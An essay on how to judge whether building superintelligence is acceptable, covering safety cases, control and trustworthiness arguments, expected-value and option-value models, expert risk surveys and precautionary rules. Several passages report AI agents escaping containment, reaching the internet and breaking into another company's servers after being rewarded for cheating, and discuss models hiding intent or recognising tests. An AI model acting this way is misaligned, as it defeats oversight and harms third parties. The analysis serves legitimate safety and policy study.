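Suppose a developer calculates that the risk of disaster is 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning is flawed. If the risk of disaster is 1 in 100 when the reasoning is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. The total risk is then about 10,000 times what the developer calculated.

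Improving the calculation within the same argument would barely reduce the total risk. Even if the developer got the calculated risk down to 1 in a trillion, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. A second, independent argument would help much more. If it also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million, and the total risk would fall to about 1 in 90 million. But two arguments are not independent if both assume that a model behaves the same in tests and in use, because both would be flawed if that assumption were wrong.

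The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights. Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds if its new flight-control software activated when it shouldn't have, but in two crashes the pilots could not save the aircraft. Congress then told the FAA to make manufacturers document their assumptions about pilots' response times, which is partly why the FAA revised its guidance in 2024.

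The 1 in 1,000 and the 1 in 100 are themselves guesses, so the corrected figure is no more trustworthy than the original. The formula therefore works better as a check on overconfidence than as a way to estimate risk. A person who claims a risk of one in a billion is also claiming to be nearly certain either that the argument is right or that nothing terrible would happen if it were wrong.

Particle accelerators would probably be safe even if physicists had made a mistake in their safety calculation, because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies than any accelerator reaches for billions of years. AI has no such record. Somebody who shares LeCun's view might put the risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed at 1 in a million, which would bring the total in the example to 2 in a billion. Somebody who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares might put it close to 1,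 for a total of about 1 in 1,000. Their totals would differ by a factor of about 500,000, even if they read the same safety analysis and agreed on the chance that it was flawed.

### What goes into a safety case

Safety engineers combine all this evidence in a safety case, a method Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not harm anyone outside the company". An argument breaks the claim into smaller claims that together would make it true, and evidence supports each of them. Someone who did not write the case then looks for gaps in it.

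The safety case in OpenAI's incident of 20 September rested on two assumptions. The first, that the model could not reach the live internet, was false. The second, that monitoring would detect a breach, was true, but the alert did not stop the run. Because OpenAI had written its assumptions down, it could see which one had failed. But writing them down had not prevented the failure, and a challenger who asked what would happen after an alert might have found the weakness earlier.

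Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could build such a case for a frontier model. The developer describes the whole system it wants to deploy, including the people who review alerts and the software around the model. It specifies which outcomes would count as a catastrophe, such as a copy of the model leaving the company's servers. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, then examines how each part of the system could cause one of those outcomes alone, and how several could cause one together. The last step matters because agents that seem safe individually may be unsafe together, as the message board before the Hugging Face attack showed.

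The aim of a safety case is to show that the chance of catastrophe over a stated period is below a threshold, such as 0.1%, with lower thresholds for worse outcomes. In its outlines of possible safety cases, Anthropic likewise hopes to put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably infeasible, and expects that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages.

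### Four arguments for safety

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make into four groups.

An inability argument claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if nothing restrained it. Experts list the ways the system or its users might cause one, then design safer tasks that need the same skills. If the model fails at these tasks even after training meant to bring out its full ability, it presumably can't do the dangerous ones either. The argument fails if the experts overlooked a method, or if someone later finds tools that make the model more capable.

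*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests arguing that the systems of the time lack dangerous capabilities, because developers already test for them. This argument works less well for the models of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could no longer argue that its models were incapable of a serious cyberattack.

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system could do harm but claims that containment and monitoring would stop it. The developer assumes the worst about the model's intentions, much as the FAA assumes that any part may fail. A team of experts then looks for ways past the restrictions. The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on alignment, but it requires the team to be at least as good as the model at finding gaps. In July, OpenAI's agents found gaps that the company's own tests had missed.

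In a trustworthiness argument, a developer claims that the system could cause a catastrophe but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. Good behaviour in tests doesn't prove this, since a model that was waiting for a good opportunity to cause harm would also behave well. Developers could try to show that the model isn't waiting for such an opportunity, or read its internal workings to find out what it represents about the safety of its actions. Clymer and colleagues think both approaches probably need fundamental advances in research.

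The last group is deference, in which people accept an AI adviser's judgement that another system is safe. This may become necessary if systems get too complicated for people to assess. But evaluators would first need a trustworthiness argument for the adviser, so they would still have to solve the hardest problem, only for a different system. The adviser might also overlook the same problems that the other system does.

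Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in this order as AI becomes more powerful. While a model is weak, developers can use the inability argument, which people can check by experiment. But once a model could overpower its developers, they would have to rely on arguments that nobody yet knows how to support. Clymer and colleagues also rated 16 specific arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three. The best-rated arguments included monitoring and getting models to reason in readable text, but models might learn to withhold this kind of evidence.

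### Paper safety

A safety case can also make people less careful. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

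People who write a safety case, an argument that a system is safe, tend to look for reasons why it is. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", which would direct attention to what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues propose using both. The developer would argue that the system is safe, outside experts would argue that it is dangerous, and evaluators would decide after hearing both sides.

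Specialists from older industries doubt that AI researchers have understood safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. The three mainly object that AI researchers mostly write about the moment of release, whereas engineers in aviation or nuclear power start a safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the machine is scrapped. As a result, they say, AI researchers argue that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it, while aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their development.

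The Hugging Face attack supports the view of Feakins and colleagues that a safety case should cover training. Some agents had earned high scores in training for seeking ways to cheat. A safety case that covered training would have had to record this as a hazard, and someone might then have asked whether it was wise to put a model trained that way into a hacking test. Feakins and colleagues also suggest that, before building a model, developers consider whether a more capable design is worth having if its reasoning would be harder to read.

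But records of careful decisions are weaker evidence for a model than for an engine. An engineer who makes a turbine blade thicker can calculate how much more stress it will take, but a developer who changes a model's training data can't calculate what the model will do in a new situation. The records would still catch mistakes that tests at release miss.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, eight days after its model reached the internet, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous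 as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complex behaviour that did not exist before.

The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how the company is run and how it investigates incidents. Before a training run, staff would write down how it might go wrong. The company would state which risks remain, keep the ability to return to an earlier version of the model, and look for the root cause of any failure. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines apply only to training, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. That leaves out much of what Feakins and colleagues would want a safety case to cover, although their complaint was that training is neglected. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was asking for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

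In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz calls the full set of guidelines a good list to aim for and far better than current practice, but he doubts that following all of them would give a company a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that the guidelines work by listing risks, and a list can leave out the one that matters. He also wants a company to count an incident as soon as a model attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it. This would also improve the statistics, because attempts are more common than disasters. A developer could measure how often they happen, just as a reactor operator measures how often a generator fails to start.

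### A system unlike any before

Aircraft makers also have to argue for the safety of machines that have never flown. The FAA lets them cite experience with other aircraft if they can show that it applies to the new one. This is easy when the new aircraft uses the same pump as the old one. AI developers could argue in the same way if each model were only slightly more capable than the last and tests in between confirmed that nothing important had changed.

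Developers may not get such small steps. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that, on the current path, the systems of the next few years are likely to bring jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones, and will increasingly drive their own development. If he is right, evidence from one model will be a weaker guide to the next just when developers need it most.

A safety case can still support a claim about a new system if the claim does not depend on how the system works internally. A developer could make a good case for a superintelligence that ran on isolated computers and could send out only mathematical proofs, which a simple program would check. The evidence would be about the computers, the checker and the people with access to the building, all of which engineers understand. The case would cover only that use, so the developer would need a new one before connecting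 the system to anything else.

For a superintelligence that writes software, runs companies and talks to millions of people, the case for safety would have to rest on the system's trustworthiness. All the behavioural evidence would come from weaker models, or from the same model in conditions where it could not have taken over. The case would therefore have to assume that good behaviour carries over to conditions where the model could take over. If there were a 5% chance that this assumption was wrong, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it was, the risk would be at least 2.5%, however strong the rest of the case.

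More tests of the same kind would do little to reduce that 5%, because they would all share the assumption. Developers would need a different kind of evidence, such as a reliable reading of a model's aims from its internal workings. They could try a method for doing this on models in which they had planted a hidden aim, and count how often it found the aim. Being able to measure this would be real progress, but they would still have to show that the method also works on a superintelligence that nobody has tampered with, and that may be better at hiding things than the test models were.

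## How much risk of catastrophe could the benefits justify?

Suppose a developer could show that its superintelligence carried no more than a 2.5% risk of catastrophe. Whether people should accept that risk depends on how much they would gain from success, how much they would lose in a catastrophe, and whether they could lower the risk by waiting. Economists usually compare such choices by their expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood.

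### The break-even risk

Let success be worth *B* and let a catastrophe cost *L*, both measured against not building the system. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected value of building is

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*.

Not building is worth 0, so building is better only if this is positive, which means that

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good (*B* = 1 and *L* = 9), the limit is 10%. If it is 999 times as bad, the limit is 0.1%. A 2.5% risk is acceptable in the first case but 25 times the limit in the second.

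Bengio will not accept even a 1% chance of something going terribly wrong. By the formula, he is right if a catastrophe would be more than 99 times as bad as success would be good, which is not an extreme view if everyone would die. Someone who would accept a 10% risk must believe a catastrophe would be at most nine times as bad as success would be good.

### When waiting pays

The formula treats the decision as now or never, but developers could also build the system later. Suppose that waiting *T* years would lower the risk from *p₀* to *p₁*, and that each year of waiting costs *c*, mainly because the benefits arrive later. Building now is worth *B* − *p₀*(*B* + *L*), and building later is worth *B* − *p₁*(*B* + *L*) − *cT*. Waiting is therefore better when

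(*p₀* − *p₁*) × (*B* + *L*) > *cT*.

Suppose again that *B* = 1 and *L* = 9, and that waiting would cut the risk from 8% to 3% but lose 0.05 in value each year. The left side is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so waiting is worthwhile for up to ten years. Building after a five-year wait is worth 0.45, compared with 0.2 for building now. A developer who checked only that the risk was below the break-even limit of 10% would have built at 8% and lost more than half of the available value.

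The waiting formula only compares building later with building now. If *L* were 999, cutting the risk by five percentage points would justify waiting up to a thousand years. But a 3% risk would still be 30 times the limit, so it would be better not to build the system at all.

People dispute every input. Amodei and his critics disagree about *p₀*, and *c* depends on what people lose while they wait. The models already in use may also be dangerous. If they added a 0.5% chance of catastrophe per year of waiting, the longest worthwhile wait in the example would fall from ten years to about five.

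*p₁* may be the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on how much safety research can achieve in the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that moves from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of an irreversible loss of control. If the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path, the risk could fall to 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of its services over five years. These figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

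Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, though. In Gan's scenario, halving the danger takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, and the final model needs nearly six halvings to meet a limit on monthly risk. If research were only half as productive, no policy could meet that limit within the year of delay the scenario allows. And even an 8% risk would be too high for anyone who thinks a catastrophe is more than 11.5 times as bad as success is good.

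### Keeping the option open

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it makes the system no safer, because people may learn how dangerous it is. Arrow and Fisher (1974) applied this idea to the environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. People who leave an ancient forest standing can still clear it next year, but they can't restore it once it's gone. If they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, they should count the chance to use that knowledge as a benefit of leaving it alone.

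The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose that *B* is 1, *L* is 9, and the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The average risk is 10%, so building now is worth 0. Now suppose that research could reveal the true risk. The developer would build the system if the risk were 2%, gaining 0.8, and abandon it if the risk were 18%, gaining 0. Waiting for the research is therefore worth 0.4 on average, which justifies waiting up to eight years if each year reduces the value by 0.05 whatever the result.

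Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. The value of keeping the option open is

E[max(build, don't build)] − max(E[build], E[don't build]),

where E means the expected value. The first term is what people can expect if they choose after learning, and the second is what they can expect if they choose before. The difference is never negative, because a person who has learned more can still make the choice they would have made anyway. Fisher also shows that the result does not depend on disliking risk. It applies even to somebody who cares only about the average outcome.

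But irreversibility favours waiting only if people learn something while they wait, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out. In the example, waiting would be worth nothing if research could not tell a 2% system from an 18% one. That might happen if developers spent the time on tests that their models recognise as tests.

Sometimes people also have to go ahead to learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI. In the model, what a company learns from using a system can outweigh the value of waiting for a better one. AI developers also learned a lot from running agents in 2026. The chance to learn is a good reason to run trials whose failures people can survive, but not to risk a catastrophe.

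Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where postponing action avoids spending money that can't be recovered but allows permanent warming. If AI is delayed, people might die of diseases that a superintelligence would have cured.

Moving faster could even reduce the total risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster growth makes each year more dangerous but shortens the dangerous period, because society sooner becomes rich enough to spend heavily on safety. This argument works only if faster growth makes society safe sooner. If the necessary research takes ten years however rich people are, faster growth only makes those ten years more dangerous.

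### What are the benefits worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studied how much risk people should accept for the wealth AI might bring. In his first model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to use it. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show what the answer depends on.

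He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% yearly risk of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% that people gain, so they should use the AI. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten times what they consume in a year. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption even at the beginning, so they should never start.

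How soon they should stop depends on how much extra consumption benefits people who are already rich. Economists often assume "log utility", which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. On this assumption, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a 33% risk of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption falls faster than this as people get richer, they should stop much sooner.

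Jones uses gamma (γ) to measure how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Log utility has a γ of 1. When γ is 2, well-being in his model is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's average. Well-being is then 6 today and can never reach 7, so no amount of wealth could raise it by more than a sixth. With this γ, people should stop using the AI after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of catastrophe.

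In Jones's second model, all the risk comes at once, when people first use the AI. The table shows the highest risk he finds worth taking.

| How fast extra consumption loses its value | 10% growth | 10% growth and halved death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and halved death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01, close to log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
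| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The 7.1% comes from the break-even formula. If people would otherwise stay at today's living standard, infinite wealth would raise their well-being from 6 to 7, so *B* is 1, *L* is 6 and the limit is 1/7, or about 14%. But Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, which would provide half of that gain anyway. That makes *B* 0.5 and *L* 6.5, which halves the limit to 0.5/7, or about 7.1%.

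Longer lives raise the limit on acceptable risk much more than extra wealth does, because a rich person gains little from another million dollars but a great deal from another hundred years of life. If AI also halved the death rate, life expectancy would double from 100 years to 200, and the limit for γ = 2 and 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%.

That is the strongest economic argument for taking a large risk, but it compares building the AI with never having those longer lives. If narrower AI systems could cure the same diseases, longer lives would not count as a benefit of superintelligence. Jones also leaves out safety research and the option to delay, and says it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. Tom Houlden adds pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code and found that some pause is optimal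 under some of his assumptions.

Jones's limits may also be too high because he treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, since nobody would be left to rebuild.

There may not be a single limit on acceptable risk that suits everyone. Jones points out that poor people gain more from extra consumption than rich people do, so they have more reason to take the risk. But a superintelligence would expose rich and poor to the same danger, and somebody would have to decide for the people who would have refused it.

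### Do future generations count?

Extinction would also prevent future generations from living. Suppose that *L* is 9 when it counts only the loss to people alive today. If the loss of future generations is 110 times as large, including it raises *L* to 999 and lowers the limit from 10% to 0.1%.

This assumes that future people would gain nothing from AI. If they gained in the same proportion as people alive today, *B* would rise to 111 and the limit would still be 10%. But most future people would gain just as much from a system built 20 years later. Counting them therefore strengthens the case for waiting more than the case for never building. In the waiting formula, *B* + *L* would rise from 10 to 1,110, while people alive at the time would still bear most of the loss from each year's delay.

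Jones gives the future more weight by lowering the discount rate, the rate at which well-being counts for less the later it comes. With infinite wealth and γ = 2, the limit on acceptable risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend lives. If AI halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer too. But almost all of those generations could have their longer lives even if people waited for a safer system, so this result does not justify taking a 90% risk now.

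The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that future people matter. It seems wrong to care less about people only because they are born later. A company that buries poisonous waste is no less to blame if the waste kills children in 200 years instead of next year. Yet discounting future deaths at 1% a year makes a death 500 years from now count for less than a hundredth of a death today. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that, with any discounting, faster growth now can outweigh even certain extinction later. Most people would probably see that as a reason to distrust discounting.

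Others object that people who are never born lose nothing. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill about 8 billion people, but the missing births add nothing to *L*. The size of the future is also a guess. If other dangers gave humanity a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending each year, it could expect to last only about 1,000 more years. A large enough guess can also outweigh any benefit. If *L* were a billion times *B*, the limit on risk would be about one in a billion, and nobody could ever show that a superintelligence met it.

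People who reject the claims of future generations can still want a low limit on the risk of catastrophe. For example, Jones's limits of 1.9% and 4.9% come from a model that discounts the future.

### What do experts think the probability is?

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A quarter of researchers gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the writer Richard Hanania concludes from this spread that the field can't agree on anything.

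AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, although Korzekwa and colleagues found that most of the groups they compared in the 2023 survey replied at similar rates. Staff at companies that build frontier models were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

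Answers depend heavily on who is asked. Organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Those people had chosen to attend an event about the danger.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a panel survey from May and June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's estimate for the period up to 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. This event differs from the one AI Impacts asked about, since most people could survive it, and humanity could permanently lose control without mass deaths.

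Individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (Yampolskiy). Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, estimated about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated at least 10%. Smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges its interviewees are not representative. Palisade found them through its own contacts, and many worked on safety.

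### Can these estimates support the calculation?

In the break-even formula, *p* is the probability of catastrophe if a developer builds a particular system at a particular time. The surveys mostly asked for the overall probability of catastrophe, which also depends on how likely it is that anyone builds such a system. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will build a superintelligence, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. The researcher would answer 10%, but the figure for the formula is 20%.

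An expert may also give a low estimate because they expect governments to step in or developers to slow down. Using that estimate as a reason not to take those precautions would be circular.

The wording of a question can also change the answer greatly. In the same AI Impacts survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 when asked when all occupations could be automated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can check how accurate experts are at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. This applies even more strongly to predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to record the outcome.

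The answer even depends on whether one uses the mean or the median of the researchers' estimates. At the mean of 18.3%, building is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is less than about 4.5 times as bad as success is good, while at the median of 10% it can be up to nine times as bad. A person who trusts all the researchers equally should use the mean, because expected value depends on the mean probability.

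Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). If *p* is 10%, building beats not building only when a catastrophe is less than nine times as bad as success is good. If *p* is 25%, the limit is three times. Amodei could answer that the risk depends on what developers do, so they can get it well below 10%, but the waiting formula would then apply and he would need to show how far the risk would fall with more time. None of these surveys asked for that figure. The institute's 2% and 10% don't provide it either, because its slow scenario describes less capable AI, not the same AI built later with better safeguards.

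The estimates do support a conclusion if the limit is very low. If it is 0.1%, about three-quarters of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the risk above the limit. Even someone who thinks there is only a 1 in 50 chance that the risk is 10%, and otherwise expects no risk, has to put the overall risk at 0.2%, twice the limit. To show that the risk is below 0.1%, a developer would need far better evidence than a survey.

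At a limit of 10%, the researchers split about evenly, and at Jones's limit of 29%, most would accept the risk. The answer depends at least as much on how people value wealth, longer lives and future generations as on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Researchers who take the danger seriously also disagree about what to do. In the same survey, 34% said a faster pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said a slower pace and 29% said the present one.

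## What does precaution require when the probabilities are unknown?

The break-even formula needs a probability of catastrophe, and experts' estimates run from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Bengio argues that this uncertainty calls for the precautionary principle. If companies and governments could coordinate perfectly, he writes, they could apply it and avoid any experiment with more than a trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled AI. But the precautionary principle is a family of rules that justify acting against a serious threat before anyone has proved it, and some forbid far more than others.

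These rules are meant for decisions under uncertainty, where people know what could happen but can't put reliable probabilities on it. Decision theorists distinguish this from risk, where the probabilities are also known, as in roulette. A decision about superintelligence involves at least uncertainty, and possibly deeper ignorance, since nobody can be sure of having thought of every outcome.

### Weak and strong forms

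Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, when something threatens serious or irreversible damage to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators had earlier made the mistake of disregarding the dangers of asbestos until it was proven to cause lung disease. By then, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

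Under Principle 15, a government could not refuse to require cheap monitoring of AI models merely because nobody has proved that a model could escape. It could still refuse if the monitoring cost too much. Critics call this weak form of the precautionary principle trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking a precaution. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people have often used a lack of proof as an excuse for doing nothing. The weak form would at least remove that excuse, though Amodei could accept this form without changing his plans.

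A stronger form came from the 1998 Wingspread Conference, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed that whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity should bear the burden of proof. Premise 3 of the argument for prudence also reverses the burden, because under it developers should not proceed until someone has shown that their safeguards are reliable enough.

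Regulators who reverse the burden of proof can ask companies to prove a new technology safe up to some threshold. This answers the objection, sometimes raised by opponents, that nobody can prove a technology perfectly safe. Reversing the burden also gives companies a reason to look for dangers. A company that may sell a product until someone else proves it harmful has a reason not to investigate. This matters a good deal in AI because developers hold most of the evidence about their own models.

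But reversing the burden of proof only determines who must produce the evidence. People still have to decide how much evidence is enough and which activities need it. Requiring a company to prove that every spelling checker is safe, for example, would waste a lot of time.

### Choosing by the worst outcome

One way to decide without probabilities is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. People could use it, for example, to choose between building a superintelligence and keeping to narrower AI.

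| Option | If the superintelligence's safeguards would work | If they would fail | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a superintelligence | Enormous benefits | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Keep to narrower AI | Modest benefits | Modest benefits | Modest benefits |

Modest benefits are better than a catastrophe, so anyone who follows maximin keeps to narrower AI. They don't need to know how likely the safeguards are to fail, or how much worse a catastrophe would be. But they would make the same choice even if the safeguards had a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing and success would cure every disease.

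The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, thought this made the rule absurd. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires taking the dull job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the other job would be. A person who followed the rule could also never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

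Harsanyi admitted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but argued that it does so only when comparing expected values would lead to much the same result. He therefore wanted people to compare expected values using their own estimates of the probabilities. This works well for flying and crossing streets, because people know roughly how dangerous they are. For superintelligence, the answer depends on whose estimate one uses. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good, someone who trusts LeCun's estimate should build superintelligence, while someone who trusts Yampolskiy's should not.

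Harsanyi's example also assumes that nobody who stays in New York will die there. If the New Yorker could be killed by a taxi, death is the worst outcome of both jobs, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. The table above similarly assumes that humanity will survive if nobody builds a superintelligence, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could still destroy it. Once the table includes those dangers, both options have the same worst outcome, and strict maximin gives no reason to hold back.

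Another cautious rule, minimax regret, takes account of lost benefits. A person who follows it compares each result with the best that a different choice would have achieved, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how this differs from maximin with the example of a dying lake. Adding a chemical might save the lake, might make no difference, or might be unnecessary, but it will harm animals that drink the water. Suppose losing the lake is a loss of 12 and harming the animals is a loss of 5. Someone following maximin would leave the lake alone, because the worst outcome is a loss of 17 with the chemical and 12 without it. Someone following minimax regret would add the chemical, because adding it can turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing can turn out 7 worse than adding it.

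For AI, though, the two rules usually agree. Building when the safeguards fail leaves people worse off by *L*, the cost of a catastrophe. Holding back when the safeguards would have worked forgoes *B*, the value of success. Minimax regret therefore forbids building whenever *L* is greater than *B*, which is the same choice a developer would make by weighing expected costs and benefits if failure and success were equally likely.

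*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) also examines giving the worst case extra weight without letting it decide everything. For example, people could square the probability of success before working out the average, so that a 90% chance would count as 81%. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good, the highest acceptable risk would then fall from 10% to about 5%. This avoids Harsanyi's absurd results, because a tiny risk of a plane crash would hardly change the answer. But people would still need a probability of success to start from.

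### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue maximin in 2006 by limiting it to the cases where it seems reasonable. Drawing on John Rawls, the philosopher Harsanyi was criticising, he proposed a "core precautionary principle" that permits maximin only if four conditions hold:

1. People can't know the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely unreliable.
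2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would secure.
3. The options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Insurance is his everyday example. A family buys fire insurance without knowing how likely its house is to burn down, because it will hardly miss the premium, it couldn't bear to lose the house, and it knows that houses do burn down.

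AI meets the condition about unreliable probabilities reasonably well. Bengio acknowledges that nobody has a quantitative model of AI's future like those scientists use for the climate, so the only figures are subjective estimates. He trusts these to some extent, as he would economists' long-term forecasts, but not enough to base policy on them alone. However, a researcher who can't say whether the risk is 2% or 20% may still be confident that it is above a low limit such as 0.1%, and can then reject the system without using maximin.

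It is much less clear that people care little about the gains. A healthy person in a rich country may not need much more than narrower AI could provide, but someone with an incurable disease might want a superintelligence very badly. In Jones's model, the prospect of longer lives could justify a 29% risk. Some defenders of maximin answer that certain outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Most people don't treat their own deaths this way, since they accept a small risk of dying to go on holiday, but they might feel differently about the end of humanity.

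The answer also depends on how long people would have to go without the gains. Under a permanent ban, they would never get whatever only a superintelligence could provide, while a ten-year delay would only postpone it for most people, although some would die before then. So the condition is easier to meet for a delay than for a ban.

Almost everyone agrees that extinction or a permanent loss of control would be unacceptable. Critics of caution can question whether holding back would secure an acceptable minimum, because people would still face pandemics, nuclear war and the possibility that a rival builds the system first. Catriona McKinnon, a philosopher who defends precautions against climate catastrophe, says the worst result of taking them unnecessarily would be wasted money. Unnecessary caution about AI could also mean losing lives that new medicines would have saved. That loss would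 be serious but much smaller than extinction, so holding back would still secure an acceptable minimum if the delay didn't itself lead to catastrophe.

The threat is realistic enough for Gardiner's purposes, though that judgment depends on the standard of evidence. The philosopher David Resnik suggests asking whether a threat fits what scientists already know and whether it has precedents or close analogies. A threat can be plausible without being likely. In July 2026 AI agents broke out of their containment and took control of another company's servers, which is a precedent for part of what the critics fear. Nobody has seen an AI try to overpower humanity, and LeCun thinks it would have no motive to, but many AI researchers take the possibility seriously.

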